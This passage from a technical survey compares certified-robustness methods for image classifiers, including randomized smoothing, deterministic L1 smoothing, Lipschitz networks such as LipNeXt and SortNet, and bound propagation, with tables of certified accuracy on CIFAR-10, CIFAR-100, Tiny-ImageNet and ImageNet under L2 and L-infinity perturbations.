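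The 2025 paper contains a separate improvement that does yield valid certificates. The full radius formula, which uses both pA and pB, can certify an image whose winning class has less than half the vote. But it needs an upper bound on the probability of every rival class, and the bounds must all hold at once. The standard way to ensure this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of classes, giving 0.001/1,000 per class on ImageNet. Delattre and colleagues argue that earlier papers, including Voráček's, divided α too little and so understated the risk. The algorithm printed in their own 2023 paper does not divide α.

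Their class partitioning method uses the first batch of samples to merge unlikely classes into one group. It starts with the leader, the runner-up and a group of all other classes, then splits classes off from that group until it has no more votes than the runner-up. An upper bound on the merged group's share also bounds each class inside it, so α has to be divided only by the number of groups, typically three to five on ImageNet. For a unanimous vote over 10,000 samples, the largest possible radius is then about 3.15σ, compared with 2.99σ when α is divided by 1,000. In tests with a ResNet-50, the method roughly matched the simple one-sided formula at small radii and the full Bonferroni correction at large ones, without extra runs of the network.

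### Smoothing without randomness

An operator can compute the smoothed score exactly for the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Within an L1 radius of 1, an attacker can change one value from black to white, or 255 values by one brightness step each.

Earlier work on L1 certificates added independent uniform noise between −λ and λ to each pixel value. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, instead draw a random threshold s between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5 in the simplest version. If s is below 1, it cuts the interval from 0 to 1 in two, and the method replaces the value with the midpoint of the piece that contains it. With s = 0.3, a value of 0.2 becomes 0.15 and a value of 0.8 becomes 0.65. If s is 1 or more, the value becomes 0.5 whatever it was before, which happens to three quarters of the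 values when λ = 2.

Two images x and x′ turn into the same noisy image unless a threshold falls between their values at some pixel. This happens at pixel i with probability |x′i − xi|/(2λ). The probability that it happens at at least one pixel is at most the sum of these, which is the L1 distance between the images divided by 2λ. The classifier's average score can change by no more than that, so it is 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in the L1 norm. Dividing the margin pA − pB by twice this constant gives a certified radius of λ·(pA − pB).

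The sum is a valid bound whether or not the thresholds at different pixels are independent, so Levine and Feizi could use a single random number to set all of them. Because image files store only 256 brightness levels, it is enough to place thresholds halfway between levels, which leaves 2λ × 255 possible values for the random number. The method runs the network once for each value and averages the results, so it needs no sampling and its certificate has no failure probability α.

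Certifying a radius of 2 requires λ above 2 and so more than 1,020 runs per image, far fewer than the 100,000 samples usual for independent noise. The method also computes the exact vote share of every class, so it can certify an image whose winning class has less than half the vote. The guarantee covers only perturbed images whose pixel values are among the 256 levels, but this excludes little in practice because any image saved as an ordinary file meets the condition.

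The table compares certified accuracy, in percent, with the best randomized results at two benchmark L1 radii on each dataset.

| Dataset | Radius | Split noise, deterministic | Best randomized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Smaller | 63.07 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10 | Larger | 51.33 | 48 |
| ImageNet | Smaller | 49 | 55 |
| ImageNet | Larger | 45 | 48 |

On CIFAR-10 the deterministic method matches randomized smoothing at the smaller radius and does better at the larger one, but on ImageNet it does worse at both. Levine and Feizi reported larger certificates than earlier work on both datasets. The networks behind the randomized results in the table were also trained on adversarial examples and unlabelled images, which may explain the ImageNet gap.

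The trick doesn't work for the L2 norm, because adding up probabilities pixel by pixel naturally produces an L1 distance. Levine and Feizi describe one deterministic L2 method, by Kao and colleagues, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of values it smooths. To keep that number small, Kao and colleagues put Lipschitz-bounded layers first and smooth only those layers' low-dimensional output. They considered the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

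### Smoothing the training loss

Gaussian noise can also help train networks that bound propagation can certify. Certified training usually works better with loose interval bounds than with CROWN's tighter ones, and one explanation is that tight bounds make the training loss discontinuous. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller et al., 2024) smooths out these discontinuities by adding noise to the network's weights during training and minimising the loss averaged over that noise.

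They illustrate the problem with the network max(0, x + w) + 1, which has one weight w, for inputs x between −1 and 1. When w is between −1 and 1, the true minimum output is 1. CROWN's lower bound is also 1 if w is zero or negative, but it equals w if w is positive. The bound therefore jumps from 1 to 0 at w = 0, and an optimiser that follows the slope toward w = 0 from above cannot detect the jump in advance. Averaging the bound over random shifts of w replaces the jump with a smooth slope that the optimiser can follow.

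Balauca and colleagues proved that the averaged loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable if the original loss does not grow too fast. It is also Lipschitz if the weights stay within a bounded region, and its local minima are less sharp. For one small convolutional network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

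Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues approximated it in two ways. PGPE evaluates the loss at randomly perturbed weights and estimates the gradient from the results, so it works even with bounds that have no gradient. Salman and colleagues had tried a similar gradient-free estimate to attack smoothed classifiers, but the attack was weak, probably because the estimates varied too much. RGS instead averages gradients at perturbed weights and is up to 40 times faster than PGPE. The table shows certified accuracy, in percent, after training with each kind of bound. Balauca and colleagues refer to CROWN as DeepPoly, an equivalent method.

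| Training bound, loosest to tightest | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
| CROWN (DeepPoly) | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

With ordinary gradients, the loosest bound gave the best network. With either kind of smoothing, the order reversed, and the tightest bound gave the best network overall. Smoothing made interval training worse, presumably because the interval loss is already continuous and the noise only makes its gradients less accurate. These results support the explanation that tight bounds train poorly because of discontinuity rather than tightness itself.

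The best smoothed result is only 0.65 points above ordinary interval training. Training with CROWN also takes a lot of compute, because the amount grows with the square of the network's depth. Balauca and colleagues claim improvements over the best earlier methods in many settings, but only when both train the same architecture. They also report a larger advantage for deeper networks, which take the most compute to train.

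The noise in this method affects only the search for good weights, so the finished network's certificates are still deterministic.

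## Certified accuracy against L2 perturbations, 2019 to 2026

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two of the four methods, randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks, as the current leaders in L2 certified accuracy. Bound propagation gives looser bounds for L2 balls, and its certified accuracy is now far lower.

Papers on randomized smoothing and papers on deterministic certification mostly report results at different radii. Their figures are still partly comparable, because a certificate at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, so a classifier's certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. Its score at 0.25 is therefore a lower bound on its score at 0.14, and its score at 0.42 is an upper bound on its score at 0.5.

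All accuracies below are percentages of test images, and years are when the papers first appeared. Smoothing papers usually certify only a sample of the test images and pick the best σ for each radius.

### CIFAR-10

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues proposed using a diffusion denoiser instead of training the base classifier on noisy images. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues trained the classifier to withstand the denoiser's errors.

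| Year | Method | Family | 36/255 (0.14) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Linear relaxations | Bound propagation | 52.0 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | Smoothing | – | 61 | 43 | 22 |
| 2019 | Adversarial training, extra data (Salman and colleagues) | Smoothing | – | 81 | 63 | 40 |
| 2021 | GloRo | Lipschitz | 58.4 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | LOT | Lipschitz | 64.5 | – | – | – |
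| 2022 | Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | Smoothing | – | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| 2023 | LiResNet | Lipschitz | 70.1 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | CHORD LiResNet | Lipschitz | 78.1 | 69.5 | 52.2 | 35.1 |
| 2025 | Denoiser, classifier trained on its errors (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | Smoothing | – | 69.6 | 62.8 | 46.6 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | Lipschitz | 81.7 | – | – | – |

The record for deterministic certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose by 30 points in eight years. The largest step came in 2023, when Hu and colleagues extended LiResNet into CHORD LiResNet. Eight extra dense layers with orthogonal weights added 5.6 points, and a better supply of training images, generated by a diffusion model trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, added 2.5. Without any generated images, the finished network's certified accuracy was only 69.2%.

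Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit to generated images being easier to classify than real ones. A Lipschitz-constrained network has limited capacity, and on real data it uses much of it to memorise outliers and images near the decision boundary. Adding easy images lets it use more of that capacity to place the boundary well. Three generated images for every real one worked best, while training on generated images alone gave 75.4%.

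By 2026, the main limit on certified accuracy had shifted from network capacity to training data. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting on a small dataset, which earlier Lipschitz networks were too limited to do. Training with generated images raised the 256-million-parameter network to 79.2% at 36/255, and doubling its size raised this to a record 81.7%.

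The best certified accuracy from smoothing has hardly improved at radius 0.25 since 2019. The 2019 figure of 81%, for Salman and colleagues' best model, is in some doubt because Hu and colleagues and Hedayatnia and colleagues both list that model at 74.9% in their comparison tables. If the lower number is right, the record is Carlini and colleagues' 79.3%. Progress has been clearer at radius 1.0, where the best result rose from 22% to 40% within 2019 and reached 46.6% in 2025.

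The denoiser's errors help to explain this pattern. The image that reaches the classifier equals

clean image + σ · (actual noise − noise the denoiser predicted).

The error therefore grows with σ, and large radii need a large σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for noise that left denoised images most confusing to the classifier, and trained it on those images. Compared with training on ordinary denoised images, this raised certified accuracy by 3.8 points at radius 1.0 and made no difference at 0.25. They certified only 500 images, so the improvement at radius 1.0 amounts to 19 images.

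Their experiments also show how much the classifier matters. When they ran Carlini and colleagues' method with a ResNet-110 as the classifier, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 69.6%, about ten points below the original result. At radius 1.0 it was 42.8%, compared with 35.5% in the original.

### Comparing the two families at the same radius

LipNeXt's record network classifies 92.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, close to the 91.2% for Carlini and colleagues' small-radius model, so the two can be compared fairly. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 81.7% at a radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

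| Radius | Smoothing (Carlini and colleagues) | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | At least 79.3, probably about 84 | 81.7 |
| 0.25 | 79.3 | Between 68.6 and 81.7, probably about 72 |
| 0.42 | At least 65.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.5 | 65.5 | At most 55.8 |

The figures marked "probably" are linear interpolations between the two nearest published values. The same method gives 69.2% for CHORD LiResNet at radius 0.25, where the published value is 69.5%, so the LipNeXt estimate is unlikely to be far off.

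The two methods are within a few points of each other at radius 0.14, and smoothing leads by roughly seven points at 0.25 and by at least ten at 0.42 and 0.5. A LipNeXt network trained for larger radii might do better there. However, CHORD LiResNet trailed the same smoothing model by 13 points at 0.5, even though its figures in the first table come from networks adjusted for each radius. Those two models were nearly equal at radius 1.0, at 35.1% and 35.5%, but the best smoothing result there is now 46.6%.

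Smoothing still leads at an L2 radius of 0.25 when neither method uses extra data. MACER, a smoothing method from 2020, reached 71.0% certified accuracy, while a straight-line estimate for LipNeXt, a deterministic method, is about 62% without generated images.

LipNeXt's three certified accuracies all come from a single network, whereas smoothing needs different noise levels to get its best results at different radii. The Carlini model that reached 79.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 has an ordinary accuracy of 91.2%, but the one that reached 35.5% at radius 1.0 has an ordinary accuracy of 81.5%.

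Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, removed part of this limitation by choosing σ separately for each image. An unrestricted choice would weaken the guarantee, as LVM-RS's choice of a conversion for each image does. They proved that the certificate survives if σ stays constant throughout the certified ball. To ensure this, they use two smoothed classifiers:

1. The first predicts the best σ for the image and certifies a radius within which that prediction cannot change.
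2. The second classifies the image with the chosen σ and certifies its own radius.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

Splitting α equally between the two steps keeps the total chance of error at α. With 100,000 samples, the split lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. The method takes about 60% more computation at prediction time.

On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report that certified accuracy improved by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 over earlier methods that vary the noise by input. These gains are relative, so a 20% improvement would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to 48%. On ImageNet, the gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

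### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

Smoothing researchers usually test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so most results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet come from Lipschitz networks. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 rose from 29.2% for a Cayley network in 2021 to 55.2% for LipNeXt. On Tiny-ImageNet, it rose from 22.4% for GloRo in 2021 to 37.0% for CHORD LiResNet in 2023.

CHORD LiResNet is still ahead of LipNeXt on Tiny-ImageNet, by 37.0% to 35.0%. The LipNeXt paper claims the best result on this dataset, but it compares only networks trained without generated images, and CHORD LiResNet was trained with them. CHORD LiResNet is also ahead on CIFAR-100 at the largest of the three radii, by 29.0% to 28.3%.

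The next table shows, for each dataset, the Lipschitz network with the highest certified accuracy at 36/255. For comparison, the third column gives the ordinary accuracy of a large unconstrained network pretrained on other images. On the first three datasets, this is the network that Hu and colleagues used to filter their generated images. On ImageNet it is BEiT, a vision transformer often used in work on smoothing.

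| Dataset | Classes | Unconstrained network | Lipschitz network, ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 86 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 82 | 48.4 | 37.0 | 26.8 | 18.6 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 88.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

The Lipschitz networks trail the unconstrained network in ordinary accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10, 22 on CIFAR-100 and more than 30 on the other two datasets. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and number of training images as CIFAR-10, so the difference between those two rows must come from CIFAR-100 having more classes and fewer examples per class. The unconstrained network was also pretrained on 940 million other images, so the table does not isolate the effect of the constraint from that of pretraining.

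### ImageNet

| Year | Method | Family | 36/255 (0.14) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | Smoothing | – | 39 | 19 |
| 2019 | Adversarial training (Salman and colleagues) | Smoothing | – | 45 | 28 |
| 2022 | Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | Smoothing | – | 54.3 | 29.5 |
| 2022 | DensePure | Smoothing | – | 67.0 | 42.2 |
| 2023 | LiResNet | Lipschitz | 35.0 | 14.2 | – |
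| 2023 | CHORD LiResNet | Lipschitz | 38.3 | – | – |
| 2025 | BRONet, a network of BRO layers | Lipschitz | 40.7 | – | – |
| 2025 | Denoiser, classifier trained on its errors (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | Smoothing | – | 64 | 40 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | Lipschitz | 41.2 | 22.4 | – |

At radius 1.0, the best certified accuracy from smoothing is three times the best from a deterministic method. The gap is also wide at small radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 74% at radius 0.5, so their classifier certifies at least 74% at radius 0.14, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. Smoothing also certifies more images at radius 1.0 than LipNeXt classifies correctly without any perturbation (57.0% for the network trained for radius 36/255).

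The smoothing record is less certain than its reported precision suggests. DensePure denoises each noisy copy in many small steps, repeats this several times and takes a vote. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) reran DensePure, with 20 denoising steps, and Carlini and colleagues' method on 250 ImageNet images. They measured certified accuracy at radius 0, which is the share of images that each method classified correctly without abstaining.

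| | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure, one vote | 57.6 | 40.0 | 25.6 |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |

DensePure had no advantage at σ = 1.0 and a clear one only at higher noise. Because certified accuracy falls with the radius, DensePure with σ = 1.0 could certify at most 61.6% at radius 1.0 in this rerun, less than the published 67.0%. The published figure could still be correct, because DensePure can also certify radius 1.0 with σ = 0.5, which degrades the images much less, and the rerun did not include that noise level.

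Shpilevskiy and colleagues propose a method that uses the original image to guide the denoising and counts each use against a fixed privacy budget. With five votes, it reached 46.8% certified accuracy at σ = 1.5 and 32.0% at σ = 2.0, about one percentage point above DensePure, a difference of two to three images out of 250.

Hedayatnia and colleagues measured their 64% certified accuracy on only 100 images, so sampling error alone could move it by about nine points in either direction. A reasonable estimate for the best smoothing result at radius 1.0 is 55% to 70%, and even 55% is more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4%.

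### Where the ImageNet gap comes from

Certified accuracy is a classifier's ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of its correct predictions that it can certify. The table shows both factors at radius 1.0 for each dataset, using the 2025 smoothing results and the best Lipschitz network with a published figure.

| Dataset | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Share of correct predictions certified | Certified accuracy |
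|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 75.2 | 62 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CHORD LiResNet | 68.1 | 52 | 35.1 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 79 | 81 | 64 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 41.0 | 55 | 22.4 |

The Lipschitz networks certify about half of their correct predictions on both datasets, but their ordinary accuracy drops from 68% on CIFAR-10 to 41% on ImageNet. Smoothing has higher ordinary accuracy on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 and certifies a larger share of its correct predictions there.

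Smoothing loses less accuracy to noise when the images are larger. An ImageNet picture at 224 by 224 pixels has 49 pixels for every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture. Averaging each block of 49 divides the standard deviation of independent noise by 7, so noise with σ = 0.5 shrinks to 0.07 and the broad shapes remain visible. The accuracy a Lipschitz network loses to its constrained layers depends more on the number of classes than on image size, and the loss is small with ten classes and very large with a thousand. Lipschitz networks therefore have the advantage on CIFAR-10, and smoothing has it on ImageNet.

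In principle, larger images should help a Lipschitz network too. Averaging blocks of 49 pixels divides the length of any perturbation by at least 7, so an attack of length 1.0 on an ImageNet picture has a length of at most 0.143 in the smaller version. This is very close to 36/255, the radius at which LipNeXt certifies 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and 55.2% on CIFAR-100. Averaging would destroy the fine detail that alone distinguishes some ImageNet classes, but the calculation suggests that the main obstacle on ImageNet is the harder classification task rather than the radius of 1.0 itself.

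#### Model capacity

One explanation is that Lipschitz networks are still too small. Hu and colleagues cite proofs that robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification, and that tight Lipschitz certificates need even more. LipNeXt's results fit this explanation. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy still rises with network size without generated training images. For example, on a subset of 400 classes, making the network sixteen times larger raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, similar growth led to overfitting.

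Increasing model size alone is unlikely to close the gap with randomized smoothing. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at radius 1.0 on the full dataset. At that rate, it would need about 17 more doublings to reach the 45% that Salman and colleagues certified in 2019 with a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters.

Comparing methods by parameter count favors randomized smoothing, because its certified classifier averages tens of thousands of runs of the base network and so takes far more computation than a single ResNet-50.

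#### Pretraining and data

Since 2022, the best smoothing results on ImageNet have used large networks pretrained by other researchers. Hedayatnia and colleagues, for example, combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a pretrained classifier with 87 million. Lipschitz methods cannot reuse such a classifier, because the Lipschitz bound of an ordinary network is too large to give a useful certificate.

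In the ImageNet table, smoothing already reached 45% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 in 2019, before it used pretrained classifiers or diffusion models. That is 23 points above LipNeXt today. Smoothing has since risen another 22 points to 67%, so by a rough estimate, pretraining and better denoisers explain at most about half of the present 45-point gap.

Training on generated images has helped Lipschitz networks less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 3.1 points, from 37.6% to 40.7%. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 8.9 points for CHORD LiResNet and 6.0 points for LipNeXt. LipNeXt's ImageNet results did not use generated images, so adding them would probably raise its accuracy by a few points.

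#### A limit of deterministic certification

Apart from sampling error, the results of smoothing show that 1-Lipschitz functions can reach a much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than LipNeXt does. Salman and colleagues proved that the smoothed score z of each class is 1/σ-Lipschitz, so σ·z is 1-Lipschitz. A smoothed classifier that certifies 64% of images at radius 1.0 therefore consists of one 1-Lipschitz score per class, with gaps between the scores wide enough for the certificates.

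It does not show that a network of practical size can compute them in one pass. The approximation theorems for 1-Lipschitz networks show that some network comes close, but they give no useful upper bound on its size. Hu and colleagues also write that nobody has shown that the gap is a fundamental limitation of deterministic certification.

The evidence suggests instead that the main cause is the difficulty of training constrained networks on many classes, and that the lack of pretraining is a second cause. A direct test would be to pretrain a large Lipschitz network on far more images than ImageNet contains. Hu and colleagues leave training LipNeXt on large collections of captioned images to future work.

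## Certified accuracy against L-infinity perturbations, 2019 to 2026

Smoothing's strong results on large images are certificates for L2 balls, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives the radius in L2. Much of the research on adversarial attacks, however, uses the L-infinity norm. To certify an L-infinity ball, Gaussian smoothing has to certify an L2 ball that contains it. This lowers certified accuracy only slightly at some benchmark radii, but at others it makes smoothing uncompetitive with deterministic methods.

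### Converting an L2 radius into an L-infinity radius

An L-infinity attacker with radius ε can change each of an image's d values by up to ε. The longest such perturbation changes every value by ε, so its L2 length is ε√d. An L2 ball of that radius therefore contains the L-infinity ball, and a certificate with L2 radius r is also an L-infinity certificate with radius r/√d. Salman and colleagues applied this conversion to their smoothed classifiers in 2019, and all of the L-infinity results for smoothing below depend on it.

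The next table gives the L2 radius that each benchmark requires. The last column gives the smallest σ that could certify this radius, which is the radius divided by 3.81, because CERTIFY cannot return a radius above 3.81σ with 100,000 samples.

| Dataset | Values per image | L-infinity radius | L2 radius needed | Smallest usable σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
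| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 1/255 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1/255 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 | 3.19 |

To certify an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on ImageNet, randomized smoothing needs noise with a standard deviation more than three times the full pixel range of 0 to 1.

The L-infinity radius converted from an L2 certificate can be exact or far too small, depending on the classifier. Suppose two linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images each have a decision boundary at an L2 distance of 0.5 from the input. The first uses only one pixel value, so an attacker has to change that value by 0.5. The second weights all 3,072 values equally, so changing each by 0.009, or about 2.3/255, is enough. Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, so the predicted class gets the same share of the vote under both classifiers,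 and smoothing has to return the smaller L-infinity radius for both.

In the two-input example network, converting an L2 radius to an L-infinity radius divides it by √2, so the smoothed classifier's radius falls from 1.245 to 0.88. Linear bounds certify 0.83, and the true distance for the original network is 1.25. On MNIST the divisor is 28, so certifying an L-infinity radius of 0.3 requires an L2 radius of 8.4. A perturbation of that size can turn 70 pixels from black to white, enough to draw a new stroke through a digit, so even an ideal classifier could not certify many digits this way. Deterministic methods certify the L-infinity ball directly, and their best certified accuracy at radius 0.3 is 94.02%.

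### CIFAR-10

Smoothing does well at 2/255, where it needs an L2 radius of only 0.43. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images with the best of their models, some of which were trained on extra data. Carmon and colleagues reached 63.8% with 500,000 extra unlabelled images. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) certified 62.6% without extra data. They trained with the TRADES loss, which penalises differences between the network's predictions on a noisy image and on an attacked copy of it.

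Zhang and colleagues' 2022 paper on L-infinity Lipschitz networks introduced SortNet, a deterministic method. The best converted result the paper lists at 8/255 is 25.2% certified accuracy, from Jeong and Shin.

| Year | Method | Family | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Linear relaxations | Bound propagation | 53.9 | 21.8 |
| 2018 | IBP | Bound propagation | 50.0 | 32.0 |
| 2019 | Unlabelled images (Carmon and colleagues) | Smoothing | 63.8 | – |
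| 2019 | Adversarial training, extra data (Salman and colleagues) | Smoothing | 68.2 | 25 |
| 2020 | TRADES loss (Blum and colleagues) | Smoothing | 62.6 | – |
| 2020 | Consistency loss (Jeong and Shin) | Smoothing | – | 25.2 |
| 2022 | SortNet (Zhang and colleagues) | Lipschitz | 56.9 | 40.4 |
| 2023 | SABR | Bound propagation | 62.8 | 35.1 |
| 2023 | SortNet, generated images | Lipschitz | – | 41.8 |
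| 2024 | CC-IBP (2/255), MTL-IBP (8/255) | Bound propagation | 63.8 | 35.4 |

Salman and colleagues' 25% is their certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.75, which just covers 8/255.

#### Radius 2/255

Smoothing's lead at 2/255 depends on extra data. Without it, Salman and colleagues' best model certified 60.8%, and Blum and colleagues reached 62.6%. The latter result is now slightly below SABR and more than one percentage point below CC-IBP, neither of which uses extra data. It is unclear how much CC-IBP would gain from the same extra images.

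The table probably understates what smoothing can do, because recent smoothing papers mostly report L2 results. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% at an L2 radius of 0.5, so their method certifies at least 65.5% at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. Linear interpolation between their L2 results at 0.25 and 0.5 suggests about 69%. Blum and colleagues gave 70% as an example of the accuracy security-critical uses would need, and no result in the table reaches it.

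The sampling ceiling also matters at this radius. Blum and colleagues trained with σ = 0.12, and at that noise level the certified L2 radius cannot exceed 0.457. An image is therefore certified at 2/255 only if at most three of its 100,000 noisy copies are not assigned to the winning class.

Deterministic methods have made only small gains since 2024. If Kaulen and colleagues started from SABR's original result, their tuned version reaches about 64% certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT improved on earlier networks by even less. Neither gain is large enough to match Salman and colleagues' 2019 result.

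The conversion also works for deterministic L2 certificates. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at an L2 radius of 108/255, which converts to an L-infinity radius of 1.95/255. This is close to SortNet's 56.9% at 2/255, even though SortNet was designed for the L-infinity norm.

Sun and colleagues' method of choosing σ for each image should help at 2/255 too, since any improvement at an L2 radius of 0.43 or more carries over. But they measured their gains against earlier methods that also vary the noise, so it is unclear whether the method would beat 68.2%.

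#### Radius 8/255

At 8/255, smoothing needs four times the L2 radius that it needs at 2/255, and at least four times the noise. Jeong and Shin's smoothed classifier labels 52.3% of clean images correctly, close to SortNet's 54.8%, but it certifies only about half of its correct predictions, while SortNet certifies nearly three quarters. The gap in certified accuracy at this radius therefore comes mostly from a difference in robustness, not in clean accuracy.

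SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz network in the L-infinity norm. Each neuron works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each input and take the absolute values.
2. Sort the results from largest to smallest.
3. Return a weighted sum with weights 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, where ρ is a constant below 1.

With ρ = 0.3, the sorted values 3, 2 and 1 give 0.7 · 3 + 0.21 · 2 + 0.063 · 1 ≈ 2.58. If no input changes by more than ε, no sorted value does either, and neither does the output, because the weights add up to at most 1. The certified radius is half the margin, because an attacker may raise one score by ε and lower another by ε.

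The example network shows why sorting helps. Multiplying the norms of its layers gave an L-infinity radius of 0.625, half the true distance. But half the network's output can also be written as

f/2 = 1.25 − max(0, x1, (x1 + x2)/2, (x1 − x2)/2).

None of the four entries can change by more than ε, so their maximum can't either. At the origin, f/2 is 1.25, which is the exact radius. Zhang and colleagues proved that without sorting or a similar operation, a network of norm-bounded layers can approximate the maximum of many inputs barely better than a constant can. A shallow MaxMin network, which sorts only pairs of values, certified 2.0% of MNIST digits at radius 0.3, compared with 93.4% for SortNet.

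Sorting thousands of values in every neuron would make training slow, so Zhang and colleagues drop each input with probability ρ and take the largest of those that remain. The average of this maximum over the random choices equals the weighted sum exactly.

SortNet's lead over other Lipschitz networks is less certain than its lead over bound propagation. Its 40.4% certified accuracy is the best of eight training runs, and the median was 40.1%. An earlier network with ρ = 0, in which each neuron computes an L-infinity distance, reached 40.06%. SortNet's accuracy under attack is 41.5%, so a tighter certificate could add only about one percentage point. Training on generated images raised certified accuracy by 1.4 points.

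At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is almost seven points below CC-IBP's. A ReLU network doesn't need to be as easy to bound at this small radius, and a complete verifier can then certify images that interval bounds cannot. SortNet's ordinary accuracy is also only 67.7% in this setting. Its CIFAR-10 version has no convolutions, and Zhang and colleagues leave designing suitable convolutional versions to future work.

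### Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet

Most L-infinity results on larger datasets are for radius 1/255. Deterministic methods have results on Tiny-ImageNet and on ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, while smoothing has results on full-size ImageNet. The 2024 paper that introduced CC-IBP and MTL-IBP also introduced a variant of them, Exp-IBP.

| Dataset | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 1/255 |
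|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | CC-IBP | – | 26.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SortNet | 25.7 | 18.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CROWN-IBP | 27.8 | 15.9 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | Exp-IBP | – | 13.3 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | SortNet | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | CROWN-IBP | 16.2 | 8.7 |
| ImageNet, full size | Salman and colleagues | 54.6 | 38.2 |
| ImageNet, full size | Cohen and colleagues | 57.2 | 28.6 |

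Certificates for 64-pixel images can carry over to full-size images, which makes results at the two sizes more comparable. Suppose a classifier shrinks a full-size image by averaging neighbouring pixels, then runs a certified 64-pixel network. Changing each original value by at most 1/255 changes each averaged value by at most 1/255, so the network's certificate still holds at full size. By this argument, deterministic methods already certify roughly 13% on full-size ImageNet, about a third of what Salman and colleagues certified in 2019.

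The smoothing figures are slightly too high because Salman and colleagues rounded the required L2 radius from 1.52 to 1.5. The certificate therefore covers an attacker who changes up to 97% of the values by one brightness step, or all of them by 0.986 of a step. They also certified only 500 images, so sampling error could move the result by about four points. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a gap of 25 points.

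More recent L2 results suggest that the gap has widened. At an L2 radius of 2.0, DensePure certified 42.2% of images and Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 40%, so both methods certify at least that much at an L-infinity radius of 1/255. Interpolating between their results at L2 radii of 1.0 and 2.0 gives slightly above 50% for both at 1.52, the L2 radius that covers 1/255, though the published figures for both are uncertain.

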